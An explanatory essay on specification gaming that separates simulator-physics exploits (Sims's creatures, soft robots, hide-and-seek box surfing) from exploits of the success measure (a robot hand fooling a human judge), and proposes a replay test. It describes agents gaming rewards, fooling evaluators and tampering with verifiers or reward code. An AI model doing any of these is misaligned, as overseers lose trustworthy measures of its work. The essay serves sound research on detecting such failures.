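# Exploiting a simulator's physics versus exploiting the measurement of success

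## What are the two kinds of exploit?

Researchers train many robots, game-playing programs and artificial creatures by automated trial and error. An algorithm tries out behaviours, a program scores them, and the algorithm keeps and varies those that score well. Designers choose the score to stand for something they want, such as walking or picking up a ball. An exploit is a behaviour that scores highly because of a flaw in the set-up, without bringing about the intended outcome. The flaw may lie in the simulated world where the behaviour takes place, or in the way the designers measure success.

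*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated humanoid robot that was supposed to learn to walk. Instead, it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground on its side. The robot came from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, explains that the simulation ran on Box2D, a program that computes two-dimensional physics. The robot's legs were supposed to be solid, but one overlapped the other, and "phantom forces" then carried the body along. A real robot's legs cannot overlap in this way, so the same movements would not give it that push.

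A simulated robot hand from 2017 exploited the measurement of success instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the hand-written score with the judgment of people, who compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This required no error in the physics, because a real hand in front of a real camera could produce the same picture.

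The sliding robot's exploit works only if the simulator's physics is wrong, whereas the hovering hand's can work even with accurate physics, as long as the observer can make mistakes. Neither requires an agent that understands cheating, although it is easy to use words like "trick" when describing the hand. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, including hovering in the right place.

### From an action to a score

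In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns reward for actions that bring the mug closer to where it belongs, such as the sink, and receives negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to move its arm, so it tries different actions, and the algorithm makes the ones that led to high reward more likely.

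Evolutionary algorithms instead find a policy by keeping a population of candidates, copying them with random changes, and selecting which ones will have offspring. They select using a score called the fitness function, which serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes the distance a legged robot walks before it falls as an intuitive fitness function. The controllers that travel farthest then breed, in the hope that their offspring will travel farther still. The sliding robot appears to have been produced this way, since *Specification Gaming Examples* lists it under "evolved creatures".

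A policy's actions affect its score through the environment. The environment's dynamics are the way its state changes in response to actions, such as how far a leg swings when a motor turns or what happens when a foot meets the floor. For a real robot, the laws of physics determine the dynamics. A simulator is a program that computes them from rules someone wrote, usually in small time steps.

The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Designers have good reasons for using one. Dharna and colleagues give the example of the dungeon game NetHack, where a program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives a learning agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly reward the running game score. In other tasks, nobody can write the goal down precisely. One of their examples is an appropriately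 polite tone of conversation.

Even a well-chosen proxy reaches the algorithm through a reward channel, which is the whole path from an event to the score. It includes defining success, sensing what happened, computing a number, storing it and reporting it. For the robot hand, a camera showed the scene from a single angle, a person watched clips of it and picked the better of two, and OpenAI's system then looked for the reward function that best explained the person's choices. The agent trained on that function. The weak point was early in the channel, because a flat picture from one side does not show whether the fingers have closed around the object or are only in front of it.

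In a physics exploit, the score depends on simulated dynamics that differ from the real ones, whereas a measurement exploit depends on a flaw in the reward channel and would still work if the dynamics were correct. If the sliding robot's score counted distance, as scores for walking often do, its reward channel correctly recorded that the body had crossed the simulated ground. The error was in the simulated forces that moved it.

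### Why researchers train in simulation

Some researchers avoid false physics altogether by training on real machines. *OHP-RL* (2026), for instance, describes reinforcement learning on a physical robot arm, with a person ready to override its movements using a 3D mouse. The tasks were modest: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag.

Cost and danger push most work the other way. Trial and error includes a great many errors, and a two-legged robot that falls over may break itself or hurt someone. MathWorks' *this two legged robot taught itself how to walk* (2021) tells how a Berkeley team therefore taught the robot Cassie to walk in software first. A simulated Cassie learned in one virtual environment, and the team then moved it to a second one with more accurate physics. (MathWorks sells the second simulator, so its praise for the accuracy deserves some discount.)

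Speed matters at least as much. Physics simulations often run much faster than real time, so an evolutionary algorithm can get through many more generations. Lehman and colleagues note that this makes possible studies that would be infeasible with physical bodies. In the human-feedback project, a person spent less than an hour judging clips of a simulated figure learning to do a backflip, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, by OpenAI's count.

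A simulator rarely matches the world exactly. Programmers simplify, round numbers off and overlook odd situations, such as a leg that ends up inside another leg. For many uses these errors are harmless because ordinary movement seldom triggers them, but a search over thousands of candidates can find them. If an error raises one candidate's score a little, selection keeps that candidate, and later generations can exploit the error further. Lehman and colleagues observe that this process amplifies small flaws, producing solutions that score highly by physically unrealistic means.

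The same pressure can lead an algorithm to exploit the measure of success. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted. Krakovna and colleagues argue that specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker algorithm would have missed.

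### Three ways of drawing the line

Researchers had traded stories of both kinds for decades before anyone classified them in print. Lehman and colleagues asked people in digital evolution for first-hand accounts, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in four groups. Two of the groups contain exploits. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the experimenter's measure did not capture what the experimenter thought it did, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution found and used unknown bugs in software or hardware. The other two groups contain legitimate results, in which evolution either exceeded expectations or arrived at something that biology had also produced.

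That is close to the distinction between measurement and physics, but not identical, because "unintended debugging" covers any bug. One such bug, which had nothing to do with simulated physics, let a program win at an extended form of noughts and crosses by making its opponents run out of memory. The name reflects how Lehman and colleagues see these bugs, as frustrating but useful, since evolution exposes a fault that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator and the researcher can then repair it. A misspecified fitness function is a more general problem. They write that experimenters often overestimate how accurately a number reflects the success they have in mind, and that this is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners.

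Krakovna and colleagues use one term, specification gaming, for all of these exploits, and define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An earlier post introducing their list of examples, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, had already grouped reinforcement learning agents that hack a reward function with evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function, but called the category "somewhat vague". The list is alphabetical and has columns for the title, description and source, but none for the kind of flaw. A boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race therefore appears directly above a creature that used a physics bug to snap out of bounds.

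The 2020 essay uses more than two categories. It calls exploits of simulator bugs "another class" of specification gaming, apart from badly designed rewards and fallible human feedback. It still counts them as specification gaming because it interprets "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. On this view, Code Bullet specified the walking task wrongly by relying on incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, even if nothing was wrong with the score. The essay also treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes or stores its reward, as a separate problem, although tampering and a poorly chosen proxy both belong to the reward channel as defined above.

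It also cautions about the word "exploit". Someone who only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is can welcome a loophole as a sign of the algorithm's power, while someone who wants the task done will object to it. Krakovna and colleagues place unwelcome tricks on the same spectrum as admirable surprises such as Move 37, the unorthodox play by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and admit they have no objective way to separate the two. Calling a behaviour an exploit therefore depends on a claim about what the designer wanted, which is easy to make for walking and grasping but won't always be.

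In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, Clune and Krakovna, published a sequel to the evolution collection, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. They treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and divide the behavior into two broad categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent does well by the scoring rules while missing their purpose, as with the hovering hand. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but the environment contains glitches or omissions that let the agent bypass the challenge, as when agents abused the physics engine in a game of hide-and-seek.

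Dharna and colleagues call the distinction between exploited rewards and exploited environments "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task. In practice, they classify a case largely by how it was fixed, since a flawed reward generally calls for a new reward and a flawed environment for a change to the environment. In one of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II found that if they left the area where the learning system controlled them, the game's built-in computer player took over and won for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic, so the case counts as an exploited environment. Dharna and colleagues say it would have counted as an exploited reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover instead.

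This seems a weak basis for a classification. The agents' behaviour and the reason it scored well are the same whichever repair the engineers choose. The hovering hand also fits awkwardly, because OpenAI fixed the problem by adding depth cues to the picture, not by redefining the goal. The category of exploited environments is also much wider than faulty physics. It includes an electronic circuit that evolved on a laboratory bench, under real physics, and picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Classifying exploits by what the score depends on gives a narrower class of physics exploits that does not change with the method of repair.

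Exploits of a simulator's physics, the narrower class, may not be evidence of anything about an agent outside the simulator. A robot on a factory floor will never encounter a Box2D bug or a phantom force. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such examples can seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world, but they reply that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, not the bug. The same doubt does not apply in the same form to measurement exploits, because real robots also have cameras, sensors and human judges.

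## How can the two kinds be told apart?

A policy's score in simulation can be too high because the simulated world is wrong, the measure of success is wrong, or both. Simple arithmetic separates the two contributions.

Write J(dynamics, score) for the total a policy can expect to collect in one run, averaged over any randomness, when the environment follows the given dynamics and the given score counts the result. Three of these totals matter here. J(simulated dynamics, measured score) is the simulated score, the number that training or selection pushes up. J(true dynamics, measured score) is the real score, which the same policy would earn in the real world if its designers went on measuring success in the same way. J(true dynamics, intended outcome) is the policy's real worth, meaning how much of what the designers wanted it would actually bring about. The gap between simulated score and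 real worth then splits in two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&J(\text{simulated dynamics, measured score}) - J(\text{true dynamics, intended outcome}) \\
&\quad = [J(\text{simulated dynamics, measured score}) - J(\text{true dynamics, measured score})] \\
&\quad\; + [J(\text{true dynamics, measured score}) - J(\text{true dynamics, intended outcome})]
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation holds for any policy because the real score is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. A physics exploit gets its high score from the first bracket, the dynamics gap, which compares two worlds using the same measure. A measurement exploit gets its high score from the second bracket, the measurement gap, which is the difference between two measures within a single world.

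Either gap can be negative. For example, a simulator with too much friction may make a walker look worse than it is. A total gap near zero can therefore result from two errors that cancel. The subtraction also requires real worth to be on the same scale as the score. This is easy enough for walking, because both can be measured as distance. Nobody has such a scale for politeness in conversation, so the measurement gap there is more a judgment than a number.

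### The replay test

The two terms of the dynamics gap differ only in their dynamics, which suggests a test. An evaluator can run the finished policy under true dynamics, without further training, and score it exactly as before. If the score collapses, it depended on the simulated world. If the score holds up but the intended outcome is still missing, the flaw is in the reward channel. Code Bullet's sliding robot would lose its score on this test, while the hovering hand would keep its score.

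*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how similar the two kinds can look with two examples of a robot fitting a part into a hole. In both, a viewer of the simulation would see the part at the right depth. In the first example, the physics engine treats contact as slightly soft, as some do, which can let a simulated part slide into place where the real part would jam. When a real robot repeats the motion, the part jams and the measured insertion depth shows the failure. In the second, the scoring program counts an insertion as a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A real robot would reach that depth and be counted as a success too.

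Looking for strange behaviour is an easier check. A debugging table in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists impossible behaviour as the symptom of a simulator bug, and a reward that rises while the real metrics don't improve as the symptom of reward hacking. This is a reasonable place to start, but an observer can miss a small gain in energy, and some behaviour that looks absurd is physically possible.

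Robotics researchers already measure the dynamics gap, which they call the sim-to-real gap. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap for a policy as its result in simulation minus its result on hardware, using the same metric for both. The survey also describes how to judge a simulator by checking, across many policies, whether those that do well in simulation also do well in reality. In one navigation study it cites, agents exploited a collision setting that let them slide along walls. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 with the default setting and 0.875 after the researchers tuned the setting.

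This comparison uses the same metric in simulation and in reality, so it may not reveal a flaw in the metric. A policy that exploits the metric equally well in both has a sim-to-real gap of zero, and a team could report perfect transfer for a robot that does nothing useful.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but attributes the gap to four sources: what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment changes, and the reward. It adds that the reward gap can come either from an incomplete model of the task or from the other three gaps, since a delayed action changes what happens and therefore the reward. Under the two-part formula, reward lost to a slow motor belongs to the dynamics gap, because the measure has not changed, while an incomplete model of the task belongs to the measurement gap.

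### Three invented walkers

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm is meant to produce a body that walks, and its fitness function is the distance from the starting point to the farthest part of the body at the end of the run. The population contains three candidates. The first vibrates its feet through the floor, and a faulty collision routine throws it forward each time. The second is very tall and falls over, so its head lands far from the start. The third walks. The numbers below are invented.

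| Candidate | Simulated score | Real score | Real worth | Dynamics gap | Measurement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrator | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Faller | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Honest walker | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Selection uses the simulated score, so the vibrator wins easily. An engineer notices that its feet are inside the floor and repairs the collision routine. The vibrator now scores 0, the faller 8 and the walker 5, so the faller wins, having previously been outscored by the vibrator. The engineer may suspect another bug in the simulator but would not find one, because a tall body really does fall that way. The walker wins only after the engineer also repairs the measure, for example by counting only the distance that a body covers on its feet. The vibrator and the faller then score 0, and the walker scores 5.

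The contest between the faller and the walker fits a definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The faller has a higher measured score than the walker, 8 to 5, but a lower real worth, 0 to 5. The definition changes only the reward and keeps the environment fixed, so it does not cover the vibrator, which loses its advantage when the environment changes.

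Skalse and colleagues also prove that such reversals are very hard to rule out. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, then any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The first result shows that a bad policy with a better score exists, but not that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too restrictive, and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for true reward and count only policies that fall below it. The gaps seem to need a threshold too, since even the honest walker, which nobody would call an exploit, has a dynamics gap of 1.

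### What the replay test can miss

Real robots often resemble the honest walker. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot pushes and turns a polystyrene cube toward set goals. The policy succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes and 19 of 25 real ones, and the real episodes took about 78 control steps on average, compared with 26 in simulation. The researchers attribute most of the difference to mismatches between the real and simulated physical parameters, which made the real cube turn too far or not far enough. The problem was worst when the policy pivoted the cube on a corner, but even then it usually recovered and got the cube to its goal. A lower score on replay is therefore evidence of a dynamics gap, but an exploit also requires that the intended outcome not occur.

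A large drop is not conclusive either. *Physical AI* describes how an early mistake can move a robot into a situation its training did not cover, where its next action is worse, and so on until the attempt fails. A small error in the simulator's physics can therefore ruin a policy that never exploited it. A policy can also fail when the physics is accurate, because the robot's camera images may differ from the simulated ones.

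To isolate the physics, *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same commands in simulation and on hardware instead of running the policy. A policy reacts to what it senses, so its commands change once the simulation and the hardware diverge. With fixed commands, the responses show where the simulated motion departs from the real motion. This locates the error in the simulator, but finding out whether the score depended on that error requires running the policy.

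Many simulated bodies have no real counterpart on which to test a behaviour. A second simulator with more accurate physics, like the one the Berkeley team used for Cassie, is a partial substitute. *Physical AI* suggests an easier check, which is replaying a sample of accepted behaviours with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or slightly altered contact settings, and discarding any that no longer succeed. This should catch a vibrator that gains its energy from coarse time steps, but it will miss behaviours that succeed only because the programmers left out a mechanism. The monograph gives the hypothetical example of kitchen robots that open a simulated drawer easily but stall when pulling the real one, which has a soft-close damper and a catch that are missing from the simulation whatever the time step.

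The size of each gap can also depend on which correction comes first. The formula corrects the dynamics and then the measure. The reverse order requires another total, J(simulated dynamics, intended outcome), which is what the policy's behaviour is worth inside the faulty simulator. For the vibrator, this number is debatable because it depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only to move an upright body across the ground, the vibrator is worth 40 in simulation, and the dynamics gap is 40 as before. If they wanted the body to take steps, the vibrator is worth 0 even in simulation, and all 40 points move to the measurement gap. The two orders agree only when correcting the physics changes the score and the worth by the same amount.

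Dharna and colleagues describe a fuzzy boundary between the two kinds. One source of it is that either a better collision routine or a rule about taking steps would get rid of the vibrator. It still makes sense to correct the dynamics first, because an experiment can measure the real score, whereas designers have seldom decided what moving through a floor would be worth. Correcting the dynamics also shows whether the behavior would still score highly outside the simulator. Some real cases are hard to classify whichever correction comes first.

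The replay test also assumes that the same measure exists in simulation and in reality. A scoring program can read the exact position of every object from a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to estimate those positions from cameras or other sensors. The replay then changes the measure along with the dynamics, so a drop in the score could come from either. Changing the measure can also create new exploits. A hand that hovers in front of a ball scores nothing when the program reads the exact distance between fingers and ball, but it may score highly when the program relies on a single camera. If the measure has no physical counterpart, the real score is undefined until the designers choose a substitute.

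### Where the reward channel can fail

Even a successful replay leaves the measurement gap to find, and the measured score alone cannot reveal it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make this precise. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of rewards R, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. The paper defines a corrupt reward version:

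$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle, \qquad \hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, and the corruption function C turns it into the observed reward R̂(s), the only reward the agent receives. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns any true reward in the shower into the maximum of 1, but returns the true reward unchanged in states where nothing is wrong. If true reward stands for the intended outcome, a policy's measurement gap is the sum of R̂(s) − Ṙ(s) over the states it is expected to visit. The model contains only one transition function, so it has no dynamics gap.

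The paper then proves that without some assumption about which corruptions are possible, no agent can reliably do well. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for every true reward function Ṙ there is an opposite one, 1 − Ṙ, and a corruption function that makes the two look identical to the agent. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower's reward or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. A policy that earns a lot of true reward in one case earns little in the other, so any policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

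An engineer who looks only at the measured score is in much the same position, but engineers can also check other evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. *Physical AI* distinguishes the objective gap, its name for simulated success that is not real success, from the dynamics gap, and recommends auditing the success criterion against physical outcomes. For a dynamics gap, it suggests measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator, or training on varied physics. For an objective gap, engineers have to redefine success and reward and relabel their data.

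Dividing the reward channel into four points of failure helps an engineer see what to repair: the proxy the designers chose, the sensor or judge, the scoring code, and the stored or reported result. A single corruption function is convenient for proofs but does not separate these failures.

If the proxy is wrong, the score will be misleading even if every later part works perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. In a sensor or judge failure, the designers chose a sensible quantity but the sensor or judge misread it, as with the hovering hand. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and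 then stops driving.

Scoring code can also turn correct information into the wrong score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studies training in which a program called a verifier checks a model's output and issues the reward. A verifier that runs only the visible tests, or that accepts printed output as proof of correctness, can reward code that does not do its job. Before any model trains on the verifier, the researchers fuzz it, feeding it many generated inputs to look for such defects.

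Finally, something may change the score after the code has computed it correctly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory overwrite its score with a higher one. They call existing examples of this sort somewhat contrived.

### Gaming and tampering

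Leike and colleagues divide these failures differently, by what the agent does. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the reward process itself. They list four components it might interfere with: the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations that function receives, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result.

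A badly chosen proxy leads to gaming, but the other points of failure can lead to either gaming or tampering. For example, a program that passes because of a bug in the verifier is gaming it, while a program that rewrites the verifier is tampering with it. Leike and colleagues distinguish the two because they may need different repairs. Gaming calls for a more accurate reward function, whereas tampering may require engineers to protect the software, hardware and feedback.

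The two kinds are hardest to tell apart when an agent manipulates what a sensor detects. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function is intact and only the information it receives is false. For example, an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera has not altered the camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. They still count this as tampering, because the picture breaks the relationship between the camera's image and the part of the world that matters to the task.

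Skalse and colleagues call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects appear in the state of the environment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use four levels instead: surface features of the output, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, and the surrounding environment. They put camera-angle tricks at the environment level, together with rewriting tests, although the hovering hand fooled its judge without rewriting anything. The point of failure is probably more useful than either set of names for deciding whether to buy a second camera or lock down a file. The replay test gives the same result for both tricks, provided the real system has the same camera and the same file, because neither depends on faulty physics.

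## Which classical cases exploited faulty physics?

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved artificial creatures that swam, walked and jumped in simulated worlds. Their bodies, made of connected blocks, evolved together with the small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, describe two faults in his simulator that creatures exploited, one while evolving to swim and the other while evolving to jump. A video on Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes "bloopers" in which creatures cheated in ways he had not expected.

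### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

Sims selected swimmers for speed. His program moved them by numerical integration, which uses the forces at one moment to estimate positions and velocities a short time later. He first used the simplest form, Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. The error is small for a slow limb, whose velocity barely changes within a step, but errors add up when a fast limb reverses direction within a few steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures exploited this by quickly twitching small body parts, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

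A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. It is only an illustration, since Sims's own model had jointed bodies and water resistance. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, h the time step, and ω its angular frequency, which is higher the faster it swings. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so Euler's method gives

$$
x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n
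$$

The energy per unit of mass is half of v² + ω²x². A real frictionless weight keeps this constant, because it loses speed exactly as the spring stretches. Under Euler's method, the energy after one step is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{n+1} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] \\
&= (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n
\end{aligned}
$$

The two terms containing the product of x and v cancel when the squares are expanded. The remaining terms are all positive, so the energy grows by a factor of 1 + ω²h² at every step.

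With h = 0.01 seconds, 100 steps simulate one second. At ω = 1, when the weight takes about six seconds to swing back and forth, those steps multiply its energy by about 1.01. At ω = 10, they multiply it by about 2.7. Sims simulated each of his land creatures for ten seconds. After that long, the slow weight has about 10% more energy than it started with, while the fast one has about 21,000 times as much.

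Water resistance removes energy, which increases the advantage of fast motion. If resistance removes a fraction c of the weight's energy each second, the weight gains energy overall only when ω²h is larger than roughly c. With the same time step and c = 0.1, the slow weight gains 1% a second from the error and loses 10% to the water, while the fast one gains far more than it loses. This fits Lehman and colleagues' report that Euler's method worked well for typical motion. Small body parts probably suited the exploit because a joint can reverse a light part more often than a heavy one.

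Sims repaired the fault, and his creatures then evolved swimming strokes that obeyed the simulated physics. His finished program used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which calculates the acceleration several times within each step, estimates its own error and shortens the step if necessary.

Nobody built a twitching swimmer and put it in a tank, so we can only infer the result of the replay test. A real limb has only the energy that its muscles or motors supply, so a real twitcher should lose most of its speed, though it might keep some because a flapping part does push some water. Replaying the same swimmer in software with a smaller time step would be a good substitute for a tank test. In the spring example, reducing h from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the fast weight's gain over one second from a factor of 2.7 to 1.1. The swimmers that evolved after the repair are weaker evidence because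 they were different creatures. Twitchers no longer won, but we can't tell from that how fast one would have swum under better physics.

Other researchers did build some of their evolved creatures. A table in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a survey of work that followed Sims, lists Lipson and Pollack as having made real robots from virtual crawlers. Their simulator computed quasi-static motion, which is slow enough that momentum can be ignored. A crawler there couldn't accumulate kinetic energy, so twitching shouldn't have helped it.

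### Jumpers that threw themselves into the air

Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the code that detected collisions and determined how bodies responded. A creature that brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that sent it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the jumpers to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Sims patched this bug as well.

Nobody built this creature either, but the inference is firmer here. When two parts of a real body collide, they push on each other with equal and opposite forces. These forces can bend the body but cannot raise its centre of mass, which requires a push from something outside the body, such as the ground. No choice of materials or motors would get around this. The same argument applies to other Sims creatures that moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, because of a bug in how the program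 conserved momentum. It does not apply to his tall creatures that gained speed by falling over, since real gravity would also make them fall.

A smaller time step might not reveal that the jumpers exploit faulty physics. It reduces errors from approximating continuous motion, but if the collision code has a logic error, that error may remain at any step size. Running the jumper in a separately written physics engine would be a better check, because its programmer is unlikely to have made the same mistake in handling corners.

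### Soft robots that chose a coarse time step

In later work, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots made up of cells. To save computation, their simulator set each robot's time step using the rule of thumb that robots with more cells are less stable. It therefore used larger, less accurate steps for robots with few cells.

The simulator gave robots with fewer cells a larger time step, so evolution could change the accuracy of the physics. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, which gave the robot energy it had not spent. Lehman, Cheney and colleagues report that the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

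The step size mattered because a longer step let a cell sink further into the ground before the simulator pushed it back. A hypothetical cell moving down at one metre per second could sink one millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and one centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. In many simulators the corrective force works like a compressed spring, whose energy grows with the square of its compression. If Cheney's simulator worked that way, a cell ten times as deep would get a hundred times as much energy. A real foot on a springy floor can at best get back the work it did to compress the floor. The simulated cell did no such work, because it was already below the surface when the force first acted.

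Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, changed the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, and increased the damping on contact with the ground so that a rebounding cell lost more energy. Raising the minimum size only excluded the bodies that had exploited the physics, without correcting the physics itself. The case is still a physics exploit, because the robots moved fast only when their cells could sink into the ground. Sims's finished program had dealt with overlap more directly, by shortening the time step whenever bodies sank too far into each other or the ground.

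The replay verdict is inferred here too, because the vibrating robots existed only in software. On real ground, a robot could not get back more energy than it put in. Some movement might remain, since a vibrating phone can creep across a table using only the energy its motor supplies. A replay with a small, fixed time step would probably show whether the robots' movement depended on the simulator's error, provided the evaluator also turned off the rule linking the time step to the number of cells.

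### Robots that walked up walls

*NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or NERO, is a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve while the game runs. Players place walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a "wiggle" that let them walk straight up the walls and over to the other side. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in NERO's game engine, Torque, but do not explain what the engine calculated wrongly. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

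It is less obvious what a replay would mean for NERO. Sims's swimmers had no real counterpart either, but his simulator was supposed to imitate water. A game engine only has to produce a world that players find convincing, and many games let characters do things no body could. NERO's designers did, however, intend walls to be obstacles, as they are in the real world. A robot can climb a vertical wall by friction only if something presses it against the wall, and wiggling does not do that. A similar real robot would presumably stay at the bottom, which makes this a physics exploit. The inference is weaker than for the jumpers because the nature of the bug is unknown.

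### Hide-and-seek on a moving box

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

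After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by locking boxes together or against walls. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last development. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing and, according to Quanta Magazine, had not foreseen it.

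Surfing was possible because each agent was a sphere whose movement action applied a horizontal force to it, whether or not it was touching the ground. This is a reasonable shortcut on the ground, where a walking or rolling body pushes backwards on the floor and the floor pushes it forwards. With real physics, an agent walking on top of a box would push the box backwards. If it was also holding on to the box, the backward push on the box and the forward push on the agent would cancel, and neither would move. The simulated force had no matching backward push, so it moved the agent and the box forwards together.

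Dharna and colleagues call surfing the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. That seems slightly inaccurate, because MuJoCo appears to have calculated the right motion for the forces it received. The fault lay in the forces the designers chose. Baker and colleagues themselves list surfing among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", separately from inaccuracies in the physics simulation. Surfing is still a physics exploit as defined here, because the simulated dynamics include the way an agent's actions move its body.

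To apply the replay test, someone must decide what sort of real machine the sphere represents. A robot on wheels or legs could not surf, for the reason just given, so its score from surfing would fall sharply, but a robot with a propeller on its back could surf by pushing against the air. The experiment stayed in simulation and was meant to find out whether competition produces complex behaviour, so there was no particular machine to test. If the agents stand for people or ordinary robots, as the aim of "human-relevant" skills suggests, surfing would presumably fail.

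Whether surfing counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. The seekers did find the hiders, and Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six stages in the development of strategy. But they also list it among unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent, and Dharna and colleagues write that the designers hoped for strategies a human player might try. The researchers seem to have left the movement rule unchanged. The hiders adapted by locking every box before building a shelter, but this only partly protected them. Their reward kept falling, which Baker and colleagues attribute to teams of one or two hiders often running out of time to lock all the boxes.

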